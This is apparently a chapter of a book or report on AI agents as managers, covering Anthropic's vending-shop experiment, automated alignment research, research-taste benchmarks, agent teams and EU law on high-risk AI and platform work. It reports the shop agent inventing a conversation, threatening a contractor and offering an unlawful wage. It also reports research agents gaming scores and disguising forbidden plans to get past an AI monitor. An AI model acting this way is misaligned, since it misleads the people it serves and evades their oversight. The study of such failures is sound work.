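AI agents give more evidence of how well a machine judges what to do than the cloud outages, which give little. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an office messaging system, and take a series of actions without waiting for a person. The best agents now do technical work that would take a skilled programmer days. Companies and researchers have also had agents run a shop and choose between research proposals, so we can examine whether systems that do technical work well also manage well.

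### A month of selling snacks

In spring 2025 Anthropic let a version of its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

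Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, filled the fridge when Claudius asked and charged Claudius by the hour. The shop therefore resembled the pumping station in which an operator works the pump by hand at levels a program has set. Buying was an exception, because Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying so that a person would always check a purchase. New prices took effect as soon as Claudius entered them.

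Claudius lost money, and many of its mistakes were in pricing. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It bought a large batch and sold it at a loss, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. Claudius also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

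The agent did better when someone else had set the goal. When asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It was much worse at working out what was good for the shop, and especially at refusing people.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know why this happened. The episode did little harm in an office full of AI researchers, but a manager ready to drop a contractor over a conversation that never happened could damage a business.

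Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. But it thought that better tools and models would fix most of the failures, and that AI middle managers were therefore "plausibly on the horizon".

### Hiring a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a sequel published in December, reported much better results. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Its inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could compare suppliers with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The business opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

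Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a boss. This was another agent, named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Its arrival changed what the shop gave away:

| What customers received | Change under the AI chief executive |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80 percent |
| Free items | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credit | Doubled |

A shop that gives fewer discounts but more refunds could lose more money than before. Suppose it sells everything for $10 and used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 full refunds a month, at a cost of $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the cost is $340. These figures are invented, but the chief executive did cut the discounts that people had complained about while allowing more refunds, which cost the shop the whole price.

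Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Even a businesslike memo from Cash contained an error. It put quarterly revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too little. Anthropic suspected that the business had started to make money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

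Anthropic gave much of the credit for the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic. In Herbert Simon's terms, people had turned a nonprogrammed decision into a partly programmed one, so some of the improvement came from leaving the agent less to judge. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, also did well. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

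These are Anthropic's impressions, not measured effects. The models, tools, instructions and team of agents all changed during the same months, and nobody compared the shop with and without Cash while keeping everything else the same. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also grew tired of haggling.

Some of the remaining failures were about authority. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, but another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When told it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the offer would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. In a vote on what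 to call the new chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that one of them, Mihir, had won the job itself. An agent that understood prices better would still have made these mistakes, because they concern who has the authority to make which decisions.

The shop used models that are now more than a year old, so its accounts are poor evidence about current models. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* describes a larger successor, which also has a lead agent acting as chief executive, but that article alone is not enough evidence to judge how well such a business does.

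### Why a shop is harder than a program

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's technical skill by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Claudius was running its shop. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

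Claudius's first month may therefore reflect the model's general weakness more than a particular weakness at management. A system that failed half of hour-long programming tasks was unlikely to run anything well for a month. The better results of the second phase fit this reading, since the newer models were also better at programming. A proper comparison would test the same model on both programming and running the shop, and have a person run the shop too. Anthropic did not report having a person run it under the same conditions.

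Programming and shopkeeping differ in a way that greater skill may not remove. A programmer who does what the client asks has usually done the job. A shopkeeper has customers who want low prices and an owner who wants a profit, and has to disappoint one of them. Anthropic suspected that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Much of management involves refusing requests. If the superintendent at the pumping station agreed to every request to postpone a repair, the pumps would soon stop working.

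### Researchers that never choose the question

AI research itself offers a cleaner test, because scientists can separate carrying out a project from choosing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each one, the work went like this:

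1. Four agents survey the existing research.
2. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing how it performs.
3. A monitor, also an AI, reads the code. It rejects methods that use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
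5. A separate program scores the result and posts it for all five to see. The cycle then starts again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is based on three to five *benchmarks*, or standard tests, for each behaviour. On each benchmark, the program works out how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The program then takes the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that closes half the gap on all three gets 0.5. One that closes 0.9, 0.6 and nothing gets zero, although its ordinary average is also 0.5. A large gain on one benchmark therefore can't make up for no gain on another. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's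 general abilities.

The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their top-ranked methods also worked on an extra, unseen benchmark, and the gains carried over to larger models. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. A team of five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each and excluding processors, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

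The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test an idea, see its score and try again, but the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so any method that did both would have won.

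A second experiment comes closer to testing managerial decisions. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. The agents seem not to have needed anyone to tell them where to begin, but this doesn't make human ideas worthless, because all the agents had read the same published research.

People still made the larger decisions. They selected the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, decided how much loss of general ability to tolerate, and set the budget and the rules. The agents were therefore doing an engineering task. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve.

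Monitoring was fairly easy because the rules were definite. A review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from cheating.

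### Which proposal is better?

Choosing what to research is a managerial decision, because it commits other people's time and money. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

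The models had to pick which of two proposals the researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, and the worst was right 41 percent of the time. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, agreed with the researcher's choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 got about 55 of 92 answers right, while someone tossing a coin would average 46 and could easily get anywhere from 37 to 55.

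Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Models of this generation can do days of programming work unaided, so progress on technical tasks has not automatically brought agreement with experts about what is worth doing.

### Noisy labels, missing results or bad management

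One possible explanation is that the experts' preferences are mostly noise. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where a version of *TASTE* was posted, thought that neither the people nor the models had enough information to form a considered opinion. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 final preferences, so the test partly measures how well a model can guess that person's taste.

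However, noise alone doesn't explain the gap. If one proposal in each pair really is better and any researcher picks it 87 percent of the time, two researchers working independently will both be right in 76 percent of cases and both wrong in 2 percent, which gives about the observed agreement. Under the same assumptions, a model that matches their choices 60 percent of the time must be picking the better proposal about 64 percent of the time. Correcting for noise widens the gap from 17 points to 23.

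The data also support this, though the samples are small. Fable 5 matched the recorded preference on 64 percent of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers shared it, and on 56 percent of the 16 pairs where most of them disagreed with it. If the model had good judgement and scored poorly only because it was tested against unusual preferences, it should have done far better on the pairs where most researchers agreed.

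Part of the gap arose because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question. Claude had written each proposal in answer to such a question, and the instructions told both people and models not to dwell on how well it did so. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right only 31 percent of the time with the question shown and 47 percent with it hidden. There were just 18 such pairs, but hiding the question raised the average of five leading models by 17 points. A bias like this can push a model below chance, which ignorance alone would not do. The problem is a little like Claudius's trouble with customers, since in both cases the model seems to have put the immediate request ahead of the larger purpose.

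The other candidate is missing feedback. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so no model or person could learn whether a choice had been a good one. Baig and colleagues used human preferences because progress on many questions in AI safety has no clear-cut measure. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested what happens when results do come back. The research problem was fixed, and the model designed experiments, read the results and decided what to try next, within a limited budget of computing time. On eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. (The estimate was a factor of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37.)

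In Sherburn's set-up, the model wrote no code itself but told another agent what to build and divided a budget between experiments. Both are managerial decisions by the definition used here. Models can therefore manage well, at least when they manage other machines and results arrive quickly. This makes it less likely that management itself is the obstacle, and it fits the finding that Chen and colleagues' agents could choose their own direction.

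*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) offers some support from political science. It compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Researchers can check a study's design against known standards, but they may need years to find out whether its question matters.

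Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the reverse. They gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because Zhong and colleagues scored proposals by how closely they resembled what people did next. An excellent method that no human group tried would have scored badly.

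Missing feedback seems the best explanation so far, with the bias towards the question on display also contributing. But people can lack feedback too. The researchers in TASTE had no results to learn from, and their first opinions hardly agreed. The superintendent who postpones repairs is in much the same position. Where AI does worse than people at such choices, the people it is compared with are often not very reliable either.

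### Who checks, in a team of agents

Companies increasingly use several agents together, as Anthropic did in its shop, and at least one of them has to be responsible for noticing problems. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why a team can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

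Letting the agents use a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Both are managerial measures that don't change the agents' technical ability.

The finding helps explain some of what went wrong in the shop. Adding a chief executive let Claudius shift responsibility for an unlawful wage offer to its boss, which approved most of what reached it. Neither agent had the specific job of checking the law. An agent with that job might have caught the legal problem with the onion contract, although one running on the same model might equally have endorsed it.

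An AI agent acting as safety lead can stop a bad plan, but it can't be held responsible as a person can, because it can't lose a job or pay damages. The company that set up the team therefore has to answer for what the agent lets through.

### What the heads of AI companies would hand over

In November 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about how much to let AI decide. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases humanity should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

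Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

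Amodei's distinction helps with his own example, a driverless car, which makes life-critical decisions every minute without gaining political power. But many decisions fall between driving a car and governing a society. Software may assign warehouse labour or suspend a driver's account, and an AI agent may set a shop's prices. The public is unlikely to vote on most of these managerial decisions individually.

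"Keeping humans in charge" is just as vague. It could mean that a person makes each decision, that a person can reverse it, or only that a person's name is on the approval. If a human manager had held Seymour Cash's job and approved eight of every nine requests, a human would have been in charge of the shop, but it might have given the same refunds.

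## European law: safety components and the automated management of workers

European Union law sets different duties for a machine that protects a water supply and for a program that manages workers. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers both when they use AI. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers equipment, and the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who work through apps. The GDPR, the privacy law behind the Amsterdam rulings against Uber, applies alongside all three.

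### Two entries on one list

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including critical infrastructure and the management of workers (*High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur).

The infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The worker entry covers AI intended for recruitment, decisions on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. Systems fall under the first entry because of the physical danger they guard against or could cause, and under the second because of how their output affects people, even when the software works perfectly.

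The infrastructure entry is narrow. *Recital 55*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. At the pumping station, an AI that watches for dangerous pressure would probably qualify, but one that runs the pump might not. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the entry "a narrow gateway" because the Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once.

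*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or better performance doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The pump controller could still count under that exception, because the hydrants could run dry if the pump didn't start.

A program that postpones the pump's repair is harder to classify. It doesn't evaluate anyone, and if it sends whichever crew is free, it isn't assigning tasks by behaviour or traits. It would be a safety component only if a badly chosen date counted as a failure, but the program may have worked exactly as its designers intended. The same is true of a scheduling program that accepted nine power plants in Spain on the assumption that all nine would obey the rules. Managerial decisions about how much risk a system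 should carry can therefore fall outside both entries.

The Act also covers only software that infers how to produce its output. Another of its recitals excludes systems that merely carry out rules written entirely by people. A fixed rule to warn the slowest 5 percent of workers might therefore fall outside the Act, although it can lead to someone's dismissal as easily as a neural network can.

### What oversight requires of each

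Article 14 of the Act requires the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk.

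These two articles apply to both entries, but the oversight that works for one may not work for the other. An operator who stops an AI at a waterworks can switch the pump to manual, and the danger may end there. Stopping a program that ranks warehouse pickers prevents new warnings, but someone still has to withdraw those already issued, so the power to reverse a decision matters more to a worker than the power to stop the system. If AI controlled a relay on the electricity grid, neither power would help during a fault, because the relay acts too quickly. People could only oversee its settings in advance. Article 14 allows this by letting the form of oversight vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and its context of use.

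Other duties separate the entries more sharply:

| Duty in the AI Act | Safety component in a water network | Program that manages workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tell workers and their representatives before use (Article 26) | Only if workers will be subject to the system | Yes |
| Tell people that AI makes or assists decisions about them (Article 26) | Seldom relevant | Yes |
| Explain the AI's part in a decision that seriously affects someone (Article 86) | Excluded | Yes, on request |
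| Register the system (Article 49) | In a national register | In an EU database open to the public |

The duty to tell workers first applies to deployers who are employers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Excluding infrastructure from the right to an explanation makes sense for a pressure monitor, which makes no decisions about particular people, but less sense for an AI that chooses which district loses power in an emergency. If that AI counts as a safety component, the people who lose power have no right under Article 86 to learn why their district was chosen.

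### The dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to both Annex III entries from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

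The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit was sold before the relevant date, the same rule covers later units of the same type and model. A private warehouse could therefore install a worker-ranking program in 2029 without these duties, provided that its developer first sold it in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. Developers who update their software every month may find the second condition hard to meet.

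The Act already allows national governments to adopt rules that are more favourable to workers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments kept this provision.

### Proof before sale

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires proof that equipment is safe before anyone uses it. A manufacturer must assess the hazards, design the machine to reduce them, document the evidence and declare that the machine meets a list of health and safety requirements. An independent body must also check certain machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning.

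That approach works because engineers can test a physical hazard repeatedly. A manufacturer can send a dummy into a robot's path a thousand times and count how often the robot stops. There is no comparable test of whether a dismissal was fair, so the rules on managing workers rely more on notice, reasons and review.

The Machinery Regulation deals with work pace to some extent. Its ergonomic principles for manufacturers include avoiding "a machine-determined work rate" and avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, one of the tasks Bainbridge warned about.

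The 2026 amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The list doesn't include Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use AI. The maker of a warehouse robot will therefore have to make it possible for people to oversee its safety AI, but these rules won't require the warehouse to appoint anyone with the training and authority to do so. General workplace safety law still applies to the employer.

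### Decisions that only a person may take

The Platform Work Directive covers automated management whether or not it uses AI. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms.

Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how its automated decisions affect the people who work through it, and to involve workers' representatives. The platform must have enough staff for this oversight, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline staff for using that authority. If staff find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

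Under the same article, only a human being may restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm.

Other decisions can remain automated, but under Article 11 a worker can ask for an explanation and talk to a contact person who has the authority to discuss the case. The platform must give written reasons for certain decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, no later than the day they take effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

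Under these rules, Uber's software could still flag suspected fraud, choose drivers and set the pay for each trip, but a person would have to decide on any suspension, even a temporary one. The Directive therefore gives the strongest protection against the rarest and most severe decisions. Pay affects every driver every day, but drivers get only a right to question how much the software sets.

A directive normally binds private companies only once a country has written it into national law. All but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and the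 Czech Republic have met some of the Directive's requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline. Eurofound (2026) noted that Germany's upper house had asked the government for a bill in September. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistleblowers.

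### One warehouse controller under all these rules

Suppose that a warehouse in Italy installs a single AI program in 2029, after all the new dates have passed. The program is a new design that moves the robots and also manages the pickers, two jobs that Amazon has mostly left to separate systems. Its legal duties differ from one function to the next:

| What the program does | Main duties | What is missing |
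|---|---|---|
| Stops a robot when a person enters its path | The maker must prove that it is safe and allow for human oversight | No AI Act duty on the warehouse to appoint an overseer |
| Plans the robots' routes to save time | The maker must show that the machinery as a whole is safe | No AI-specific duties, unless a failure would endanger someone |
| Sets one interval between shelves for all pickers | The maker must consider ergonomics, and the employer must protect health | Probably no AI Act duties |
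| Measures each picker's speed and assigns work accordingly | Articles 14 and 26, notice to workers, and explanations of serious decisions | No fixed limit on pace |
| Dismisses the slowest pickers | The same, plus the GDPR's limit on purely automated decisions | No general rule that only a person may dismiss, because the GDPR allows exceptions |

The most serious gap in the law concerns the interval between shelves, which sets the pickers' pace. The interval's purpose is performance rather than safety, and the program has not malfunctioned when a picker strains a shoulder at the intended pace. The program also doesn't assign tasks by individual behaviour, because every picker gets the same interval. A lawyer could argue that the worker entry covers the interval as a decision about the terms of work, but no court has had the chance to rule on this.

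The pickers still have some protection under a 1989 European directive, which requires employers to adapt work to the individual and to reduce the harm from work at a predetermined rate, whether a person or a machine sets that rate. But this general duty doesn't include the AI Act's requirements for logs, a trained overseer or advance notice. If the warehouse cut the interval from 12 seconds to 8, an inspector investigating subsequent injuries might struggle to find out who had chosen the new figure.

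The rules could also discourage programs that accommodate slower or injured pickers. A program that gives such a picker a longer interval uses data about that person, which probably makes it high-risk, while one that sets 8 seconds for everybody probably isn't.

A food courier would have better protection than the picker on some points. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers, and it allows only a person to close a courier's account. Neither rule applies to the warehouse, because it isn't a digital labour platform, even if its software is very similar.

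### Whether the human review is real

Critics of these laws argue that a company can satisfy them by paying somebody to click "approve". Uber's record gives this argument some support. The Amsterdam court found Uber's reviews little more than symbolic, and CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions from 2018 to 2022 that led to the Dutch fine. The GDPR's limit on automated decisions applied for most of that period. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. It has since appealed the fine, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

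Review can also be weak where it takes place. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate.

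A low rate of changes is ambiguous, since staff would also rarely intervene if the software were rarely wrong. Lack of time is a more straightforward problem. Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers a week. If each review takes ten minutes, five reviewers working 35 hours a week can handle them all. If a proper review takes an hour, because the reviewer calls the driver and checks the route, the platform needs 29 reviewers. The Directive requires "sufficient" staff, which leaves platforms a lot of latitude within that range.

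Defenders of human review can reply that Uber's case shows what happens without a real review, and that the courts and the regulator did not accept a review in name only. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator says that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software, Rijo reports. The Directive also protects reviewers who disagree with the software and gives drivers written reasons they can challenge, which makes it easier to expose a reviewer who approves everything. The European Commission presents human review together with rights to information and to contest decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

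Some evidence also suggests that reconsidering a case helps. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third had lost access to an account through an algorithm at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Many of the original decisions were therefore wrong and were corrected, but only after the workers had lost access. The Directive would involve a person before the suspension, when the worker's income could still be protected, though the survey can't show how many mistakes that person would catch.

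Review probably works better for correcting factual mistakes than for correcting policies. A reviewer can find out that a driver took a detour because a road was closed. But if the software flags everyone whose trips run 10 percent over the expected distance, a reviewer who sees one driver at a time has little basis for saying the limit should be 20 percent. The evaluation every two years is better suited to that question because it covers the effect on all drivers.

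Green's own proposal goes further. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. That would bring automated management closer to how the EU treats machinery. Before its software could flag any drivers, a platform under such a rule might have to test its reviewers on cases with known errors and show how many they caught.

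## What evidence would tell the two effects apart

Companies often automate engineering tasks and managerial decisions together, so comparing automated sites with unautomated ones measures the combined effect of both changes. The injury study of Amazon's warehouses had this problem because the robots came with higher quotas. The factory studies by Bloom, Dixon and their colleagues had a related problem because they recorded which technology a firm owned but not whether software made any of the firm's decisions.

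### Four injury rates

Suppose that four groups of warehouses are alike except in how they move shelves and set quotas. Their yearly injury rates per 100 workers, all invented, are:

| | Supervisors set the quotas | Software sets the quotas |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers walk to the shelves** | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| **Robots bring the shelves** | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Robots alone lower the rate by 1.0, and automated quotas alone raise it by 1.5. If the two effects simply added up, a warehouse with both would have a rate of 5.0 − 1.0 + 1.5, or 5.5. The actual rate is 7.0, and the difference is the interaction effect:

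interaction effect = 7.0 − 4.0 − 6.5 + 5.0 = +1.5

A plausible reason, as at Amazon, is that the robots remove natural pauses.

A researcher who can visit only fully automated and fully unautomated warehouses sees injury rates of 7.0 and 5.0, and reports that "automation" adds 2.0 injuries. That is correct, but it doesn't show what to change. At a fully automated warehouse, giving the quotas back to supervisors would cut the rate from 7.0 to 4.0, while removing the robots would cut it only to 6.5. The researcher would see the same 2.0 if the robots had caused the whole increase, but then changing the quotas would achieve nothing. Visiting more warehouses of the same two types would make the 2.0 more precise but wouldn't show how much the robots and the quotas each contributed.

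The table also shows that robots lower the rate by 1.0 where supervisors set the quotas and raise it by 0.5 where software sets them. Two careful studies could therefore find opposite effects of robots, with both findings correct for the warehouses studied.

### Designs that could separate them

A *two-by-two trial* would randomly assign warehouses to the four groups, and could measure each effect separately as well as their interaction. The groups must not affect one another, as they would if the company sent its urgent orders or its fastest pickers to the robotic sites. The quota also has to be equally demanding in every group. A target of 300 items an hour may be reasonable at a robotic station but impossible for someone who walks, so the researchers would have to set the quota by a rule, such as the pace that three-quarters of workers already reach, instead of using one number for every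 group.

The interaction is the hardest part to measure. With 1,000 workers in each group, the predicted counts in the table are 50, 65, 40 and 70 injuries a year, which gives an interaction of 15 injuries. Chance variation in the four counts gives that estimate a standard error of 15, so the result could easily be zero or 30. With 5,000 workers in each group, the interaction would be 75 injuries with a standard error of about 34. That is just enough to distinguish it from zero, provided the buildings don't differ in other ways. Few companies would choose at random which buildings get robots on that scale.

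*Staggered introduction* is more practical. The company introduces one kind of automation at different sites on different dates and leaves the other kind unchanged, so the sites still waiting show what would have happened without the change. Suppose two warehouses both have robots, and software takes over setting quotas at site A a year before site B. During that year, the injury rate rises from 4.0 to 7.2 at A and from 4.1 to 4.3 at B. The estimated effect of automating the quotas is 3.2 − 0.2, or +3.0.

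This assumes that A and B would have changed by the same amount without the rollout. That fails if the company starts with the sites where injuries are already rising, or introduces a new safety policy at A in the same month. If the effect keeps growing after the first year, A also becomes a poor comparison for B when the rollout reaches B. The +3.0 applies only to warehouses with robots. To measure the interaction, the company would need a second rollout at warehouses where people walk, where the effect should be +1.5.

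The remaining option is to *switch one function off* and leave the other running, preferably several times and in a random order. Amazon's pause in speed warnings was an unplanned test of this kind, while the tests that ran AI cooling on alternate days were planned. Each site is compared with itself, so differences between buildings matter less. But the method works only if the effect stops when the function does. Cooling equipment settles within hours, whereas a strained shoulder can take months to show. If half the extra injuries in the first month of a pause come from earlier strain, the rate falls only from 7.0 to 5.5, and the pause looks half as effective as it is. Workers who expect the quotas to return may also keep up their old pace.

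Switching off automation to measure its effect is mostly useful for managerial decisions. A warehouse company can quickly stop issuing automatic quotas, but it can't stop the robots and have pickers walk around a storage area designed for machines.

### When managers overrule a hiring test

Researchers have tested changes to managerial decisions alone, mostly in hiring and assigning work. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied the staggered introduction of an online test at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the grade but let them hire whomever they preferred, so the test was decision support.

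Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed in the job about 25 percent longer. Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. Managers who overruled the test one standard deviation more often than average had hires who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of the workers, was no better among these managers' hires, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

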